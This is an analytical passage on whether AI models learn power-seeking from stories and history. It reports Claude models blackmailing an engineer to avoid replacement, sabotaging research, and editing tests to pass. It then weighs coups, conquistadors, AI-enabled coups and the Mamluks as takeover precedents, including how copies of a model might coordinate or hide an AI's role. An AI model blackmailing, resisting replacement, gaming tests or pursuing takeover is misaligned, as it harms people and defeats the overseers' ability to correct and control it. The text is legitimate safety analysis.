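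Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations with users, but in the test the model worked on its own with tools such as email. They think the training didn't prepare the model for this kind of work, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and doing what it expected an AI in that story to do.

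To test this explanation, they changed the AI's name in a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under other, randomly chosen names, although it still did so fairly often as Claude. Because a new name can change which character the model thinks it is playing but can't make it better at sabotage, the result is good evidence that the character affects the model's propensity to misbehave. It doesn't show where the other characters' tendency to misbehave came from.

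To give models better characters to draw on, the researchers then had a model write stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of the values it wants Claude to have. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described events no more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user. Training on a large collection of these stories and other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

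Fiction therefore helped more here than it did for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's models were presumably much larger, and its stories described the AI's reasons as well as its actions. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features mattered, and say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in these tests. This result is a little less impressive because the scenario is now famous and newer models may recognise it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided that problem by using models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenario. Good behaviour in one kind of test also doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project only two months after Anthropic published these results.

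### Did stories about evil AI cause the blackmail?

Anthropic wrote that it believed the original source of Claude's blackmail attempts was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Leistner, 2026, *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*).

The experiments don't establish this. They show that good stories reduce blackmail, which could be true whatever caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues also nearly eliminated misconduct in the tests by training a model on conversations in which it gave users thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas, but that doesn't show that Claude had turned to blackmail because it had read too little advice.

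A critic offers two other explanations for Claude's blackmail in *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* ("hyperstition" is the idea that writing about evil AI helps to create it). The first is that Claude was imitating people. Many stories feature human blackmailers and resentful employees, and a scenario that mentions both a looming dismissal and a secret affair strongly suggests such a story. The second is that reinforcement learning had given Claude a weak drive to seek power, and it could infer that blackmail would help. In either case, many stories about admirable AIs might have overwhelmed the original cause.

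Kutasov and colleagues have some evidence against the second explanation, because their models' behaviour kept improving with further reinforcement learning. But they used tasks designed to teach harmlessness. A drive to seek power would more likely come from tasks that reward success, such as difficult programming problems, so this experiment probably wouldn't have revealed it.

The AI Futures Project doubts that stories matter much. It has an interest in the answer, because some readers of *AI 2027* told it that publishing such scenarios could bring about the behaviour it was warning against. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, it argues that post-training has far more influence than pretraining. For example, Claude seems to care about animal rights, although most people who write on the internet care less about them and most fictional robots have other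 interests. The project also notes that when Hu and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude cheating, realistic post-training removed most of the effect.

Tice and colleagues' results are some evidence against this, since a gap of 25 percentage points survived their post-training. But that gap came from good examples. Bad examples had a lasting effect only when they came late, and more intensive post-training might have removed even that effect.

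The AI Futures Project also calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean", given the thousands of existing stories about AI. This seems right for a typical story. As an exception, the Project allows that if *AI 2027* turned out to be eerily accurate, a future AI might identify with the AI in it, much as the AI in Gwern's story identified with Clippy.

A more direct test would pretrain one model without stories about villainous AIs and another without stories about human blackmailers, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Until somebody does this with a capable model, the most reasonable view is probably that writing about AI somewhat influences how models act in situations their later training didn't cover. How much of that influence comes from fictional villains is unknown.

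### A familiar script as a suggestion

None of these experiments measured whether stories make a model better at seizing power. Stories could still make an attempt more likely by suggesting something the model can already do.

Yudkowsky's essay supports this, although he was making a different point. He wrote that when a question has an enormous number of possible answers, the hardest part is finding one that deserves attention. He objected to starting a discussion of AI with *The Matrix* because the film presents one very specific possibility without evidence for it. A story can likewise present one specific option to a model that is deciding how to act, and that option may be practical even if the story is absurd.

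Stories could make a model succeed at blackmail more often without making it more skilled, by making it consider blackmail more often. Suppose a model considers blackmail in 1% of the situations where it is possible, attempts it half the times it considers it, and succeeds in a fifth of its attempts. It then succeeds in 0.1% of the situations where blackmail is possible. If stories raise the first figure to 20% and the other two rates stay the same, it succeeds in 2%, or twenty times as often.

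The critic of Anthropic replies that a superhuman AI would not need people to give it ideas. A model that is good at programming can work out that editing the tests would let it pass them, and a sufficiently capable AI could discover takeover strategies in the same way. This is probably true of such an AI. Suggestions would matter most to a less capable model that could carry out an action but wouldn't have thought of it. Even then, removing stories about AI might not help much, because crime novels and news reports contain many of the same ideas.

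An AI that follows a fictional script can also end up with a bad plan. Blackmailing an engineer by company email works well as a plot twist, but it gives written proof of the AI's intentions to someone who wants to replace it. An AI that acted like a film villain would probably fail early and visibly, as the sceptics expect.

Realistic scenarios are more likely to suggest a method that works, because their writers have tried to remove the obvious mistakes. But an AI can't learn from a scenario whether a particular company's staff are as inattentive as the plot requires. It would have to find that out itself, and asking around might alert the staff.

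## Would lessons from human power grabs fit an AI's situation?

Even the best account of a coup describes another country's army, often in another century. To use it, a reader has to notice that it is relevant to the present problem, work out which parts correspond, and discard the parts that don't. Guicciardini doubted that many people could do this. Psychologists call it analogical transfer and have measured how often people manage it.

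### Noticing that a story is relevant

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a medical puzzle. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time. Only 8% of the students who were given the puzzle by itself found this solution.

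Other students first read about a general who wanted to capture a dictator's fortress. Mines on the roads would blow up a large force, but small groups could pass safely, so the general split the army into small groups that converged on the fortress along different roads. Of the students who read this and heard that it might contain a hint, 76% solved the puzzle.

The hint made a large difference in another experiment, in which students memorised the fortress story and two unrelated ones, then tried the puzzle. Eleven of the 12 who got a hint solved it, compared with 3 of the 15 who didn't. The groups were small, but both remembered the story equally well, so the students without a hint had the knowledge they needed but mostly failed to see that it applied. When Gick and Holyoak left out the unrelated stories, 43% solved the puzzle before getting a hint and 76% had solved it by the end.

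A story can also lead people to a bad solution. Among students who had to solve the general's problem themselves, 24 suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road. Of these, 42% went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, compared with 14% of the others. That wouldn't work, because the rays would damage the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. The students may not have believed in the idea, since they were told to write down everything they thought of. But students who read the full story also came up with fewer alternatives, averaging about 1.2, compared with 2.1 for those who read no story. A plotter with a famous coup in mind may likewise stop looking for other options too soon.

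Comparing cases seems to help people learn from them. In *Learning and Transfer*, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) used case studies to teach negotiation strategies to novices. People who compared two cases did much better than those who studied the same two separately, and more help with the comparison made them more likely to use the strategy in a face-to-face negotiation. This is better evidence for learning from text than most, because the other negotiator could respond. But most adults have bargained before, so these novices probably already had many of the skills they needed.

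### Do language models see the parallel?

A model can compare far more cases than any person, provided it can look past their surface details. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (2026) reports that, in earlier studies, older models did as well as people when two stories looked alike, but often did worse than chance when the stories shared only their underlying structure.

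Stronger models are much better at recognizing parallels between stories. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) had models score stories by how closely they paralleled a given one. The parallel stories illustrated the same proverb, sometimes in completely different settings. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked a parallel story above an unrelated one 89% of the time. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters did so 45% of the time, no better than chance. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) found that models tended to succeed when their internal representations of the two stories were closely aligned, even if the stories had few words in common.

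These models were explicitly looking for parallels, like the students who got a hint. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) tested models without a hint. They asked three models for solutions to 50 research problems and had another model judge whether each solution was new.

| What the models had to do | Share of solutions that were new |
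|---|---|
| Suggest a solution | 2% to 9% |
| Suggest a solution from another field | 22% to 38% |
| First write out an analogy with a problem in another field | 50% to 69% |

Human judges found about two thirds of the solutions based on analogies reasonable. The low figure for the first prompt isn't exactly a failure, because that prompt didn't ask for anything new and the standard solution to a problem may well be the best one. But the models knew many relevant ideas that they didn't mention until they were prompted to look for them. This would be a minor obstacle for an AI that wanted to learn from history, because it could give itself the same instruction.

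Models may even be better than people at choosing what to borrow from another domain. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) asked 140 people and seven models to improve a product, such as a backpack, in some cases using a random source of inspiration, such as a cactus. Models tended to borrow structures and functions, while people tended to borrow surface features. A reader of coup histories should also borrow structures and functions, since surface details such as uniforms and slogans rarely matter.

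But what a model read in training can be hard to use for a new purpose. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained small models on statements linking two things. The models could complete the statements but scored close to zero at reversing those they had seen in only one direction. They did well when the researchers put the original statement in the prompt, even among irrelevant ones. In a maze experiment, agents were poor at finding objects they had often passed but never had to reach, and records of their earlier trips helped only partly.

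A model that has read about a coup as history might similarly fail to recall it when facing a problem in a company. This is less likely with famous coups, which people have written about from many angles. An AI could also search for accounts and reread them, but it would have to find the right text itself, whereas Lampinen and colleagues made sure their models got it.

### Coups as coordination

The most useful lesson from past coups would be a general explanation of why they succeed. Naunihal Singh offers one in *Seizing Power* (2014). According to Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016), the book compares three ways of thinking about coups. A coup could be like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or like an election, which the more popular side wins. Singh, who studied ten coups and coup attempts in Ghana in detail, prefers the third model, a coordination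 game in which officers try to join the side they expect to win.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose an officer values being on the winning side at 1 and being on the losing side at 0, and gets an extra benefit b from siding with the government whatever happens. If the officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, joining it is worth p, and staying loyal is worth 1 − p + b. The officer should therefore join if

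p > (1 + b) / 2

If b is 0.2, the threshold is 60%, so even an officer who prefers the government will join a coup that seems likely enough to succeed. But the coup's chances depend on what the other officers do, and they are making the same calculation. The same officers, with the same opinions of the president, will join and make the coup succeed if they all expect it to succeed, but stay loyal and make it fail if they all expect it to fail.

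If Singh is right, many historians' explanations of coups would mislead an AI. A coup may have succeeded because officers thought their colleagues would join, even if historians attribute it to the president's unpopularity. The record rarely shows what officers expected of one another.

Anderson adds that game theory explains little without an understanding of the society. Countries where bloodless coups are routine need a different analysis from a country like Chile, where Augusto Pinochet's 1973 coup broke completely with what people regarded as legitimate. This fits the calculation, because the government's legitimacy affects both b and what officers expect of one another.

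Some of what makes a coup work among officers would carry over to an AI better than the rest.

| What plotters rely on | Why it works among officers | Would it work for an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Soldiers are used to obeying their superiors | Only through a person who has rank |
| Personal loyalty | Officers have served together for years | Probably not with people, but perhaps among copies of one model |
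| Legitimacy | Some citizens accept army rule | Hardly, since few people see an AI as a possible ruler |
| Expectations about who will win | Nobody wants to be on the losing side | Yes, in any group whose members have to guess what the others will do |

The logic of expectations also applies to directors deciding whether to desert a chief executive, and to people deciding whether to resist an AI. But most people would presumably value siding with other people over an AI much more than officers value siding with a particular president. If b is 1 or more, the threshold reaches 100%, and people would not join the AI however likely it was to win. This protection only works if people know that an AI is involved, and Christiano warned that the AI might be able to hide this.

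Copies of the same model might find it easier to coordinate than military officers plotting a coup do. An officer has to sound out colleagues, and many plots fail at that stage, whereas a copy may predict what another copy will do by considering what it would do itself. Coup histories can't teach a model how far to rely on this, because human plotters have never been copies of one another.

### The conquistadors

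Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, used three conquests from the early sixteenth century to argue against the common assumption that taking over the world requires more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about a thousandth as many soldiers as the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had. He knew very little about the country, had defied his superiors by going, and had to defeat a force they sent to arrest him, yet he ruled Mexico two years later. Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire with a similarly tiny force while fighting other Spaniards. Afonso de Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal from opponents with technology much like his own.

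Kokotajlo thinks that better technology explains only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors could have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He thinks the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, including knowing when they could get away with breaking their word. He concludes that an AI might need only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning to take over, rather than godlike powers.

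Critics replied that smallpox and other European diseases were mostly responsible for the conquests. Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that it helped the Spaniards only by weakening their enemies and causing chaos. Even if the Aztecs had lost 90% of their strength, they would still have outnumbered Cortés by a hundred to one. A critic objected that a society that loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its power, because its chain of command collapses. That is a good point, but losses on that scale took most of a century, and Tenochtitlan fell within about two years of Cortés's landing.

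Kokotajlo once conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three histories of the period. The concession seems right, at least for Peru. When Pizarro arrived, two half-brothers had just fought a civil war over the Inca throne, and an epidemic may have started the war by killing their father.

Local allies are a more serious problem for the argument. Only about a thousand Spaniards took part in the final siege of Tenochtitlan, alongside tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other places hostile to the Aztecs. Kokotajlo regards the alliances as a sign of the Spaniards' cunning, and asks why no local ruler managed to exploit the quarrels among the Spaniards instead. But the Tlaxcalans had good reasons of their own for fighting the Aztecs. The conquest shows that a few outsiders can end up in control of a large coalition,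 which is still impressive, but not that they can defeat an empire by themselves.

The East India Company's victory at Plassey in 1757, which gave it control of Bengal, also depended on local help. Robert Clive won largely because Mir Jafar, who commanded the ruler's army, had agreed to change sides. Conquests like these resemble coups more than the small number of invaders suggests, because they depend on people deciding whom to back. Kokotajlo imagines an AI version in which people with AI advisers compete against people without them, and the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers.

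Three famous winners are also a biased sample. Kokotajlo replies that three such conquests by people from one small region, at about the same time, can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors had few failures. But some of their expeditions were disasters. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force that tried to arrest Cortés, marched inland in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, only four of whom are known to have survived.

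### What did Pizarro take from Cortés?

If Kokotajlo is right, there are precedents for small, badly informed groups taking great power, and any AI can read about them. But the conquistadors had very little to read. Cortés could find no book about Aztec politics, and Pizarro was probably illiterate. Their success is therefore poor evidence that studying other people's power grabs works.

Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' skill to experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had spent more than a hundred years taking ports and building forts around Africa. They had rehearsed on smaller targets, which sceptics say an AI couldn't do. Kokotajlo accepts that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might have the same benefits. The sceptics would deny this, and the conquistadors'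 example can't settle the question, because nobody thinks they won by being more intelligent than the Aztecs.

Cortés took the Aztec emperor Moctezuma captive in 1519 and tried to rule through him, and in 1532 Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa. Kokotajlo presumes that Pizarro was following Cortés's example, which is plausible, since Spaniards everywhere had heard about Mexico. But Spaniards had been seizing local chiefs in the Caribbean and Panama for years, and Pizarro had fought there himself, so he might have done the same in Peru without Cortés's example.

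Pizarro perhaps learned more from Cortés about how much capturing a ruler could achieve against an empire, and how richly Spain would reward it, than about how to do it. He could use the example because he already had the skills it required. An AI that had only read about such captures would be more like a clerk in Seville who had heard the same news but lacked the skills to act on it.

The Inca ruler Atahualpa had probably never heard of Moctezuma. Japan's leaders, by contrast, had read reports of Britain's defeat of China in the Opium War before American warships arrived in 1853. Japan kept its independence and soon modernised its army. It had other advantages, including its distance from Europe, but knowing what had happened to a neighbour probably helped. People facing an AI would be more like the Japanese than the Incas in this respect, since they can read the same histories as the AI.

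### Coups without soldiers

All these power grabs depended on human followers. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that this may change. Even dictators now need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do all these jobs, a leader could make the systems loyal to one person and wouldn't need to win anyone over. An AI's developers might also give it secret loyalties, or a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup.

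Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, persuasion and weapons development. Two of the three dangers they describe also require governments or armies to have deployed such systems. They are mainly concerned with people who use AI to seize power, but they add that a leader might unknowingly rely on AI systems that have their own goals and could later take power for themselves.

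If they are right, some of the main obstacles to a coup would disappear, and so would much of the value of studying past coups. The colonel would no longer need to decide whether to trust the garrison commander, because there would be no human garrison to command. The private conversations missing from coup histories would matter much less. But nobody has seized power with an automated army, so an AI would find no accounts of what goes wrong.

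An AI might also draw the wrong lessons from the accounts it has. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. According to Singh, other forces often stay out because their officers expect the coup to succeed. Machines that followed fixed instructions to defend the constitution would keep defending it whichever side seemed to be winning. A few automated battalions might therefore achieve less against an automated army than a few human battalions have against a human one.

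The older lessons would still apply during the transition to full automation. Davidson and colleagues don't expect that transition to happen overnight, and until it is complete, engineers, officials and judges can object to making the systems loyal to one person. Whether they do will depend partly on whether they expect others to back them. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. This resembles the counterbalancing already used by rulers at risk of coups, and plotters would again need to coordinate with one another.

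In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, a sultan of Egypt who distrusted his own relatives, tried to create an army loyal to him alone. He bought about a thousand Turkic boys and had them trained as elite slave soldiers, known as Mamluks. Two rules limited their power. Their sons could not become Mamluks, and their land returned to the state when they died. The Mamluks served al-Salih well, and were defeating a French crusade when he died. But his son Turanshah threatened to purge their senior commanders, and in May 1250 the Mamluks killed him. They then ruled Egypt for 267 years and took control of recruiting and training their own successors.

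Some writers see the Mamluks' seizure of power as a precedent for AI takeover, since the Mamluks' masters had chosen them, trained them to be loyal and gradually handed them power. Turkic slave soldiers had already murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil in 861, and the sultan al-Salih may well have known this but feared his relatives more. The comparison with AI is weak in one respect, because the Mamluks had lived and fought together for years and each had a good idea of what the others would do. Copies of a model would have this advantage only if they could predict one another.

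The Mamluks learned to rule by commanding troops and doing much of the sultan's work, not from accounts of earlier revolts. By 1250 they had practised most of what they needed. An AI that people put in charge of supplies, budgets and security would get the same kind of practice.
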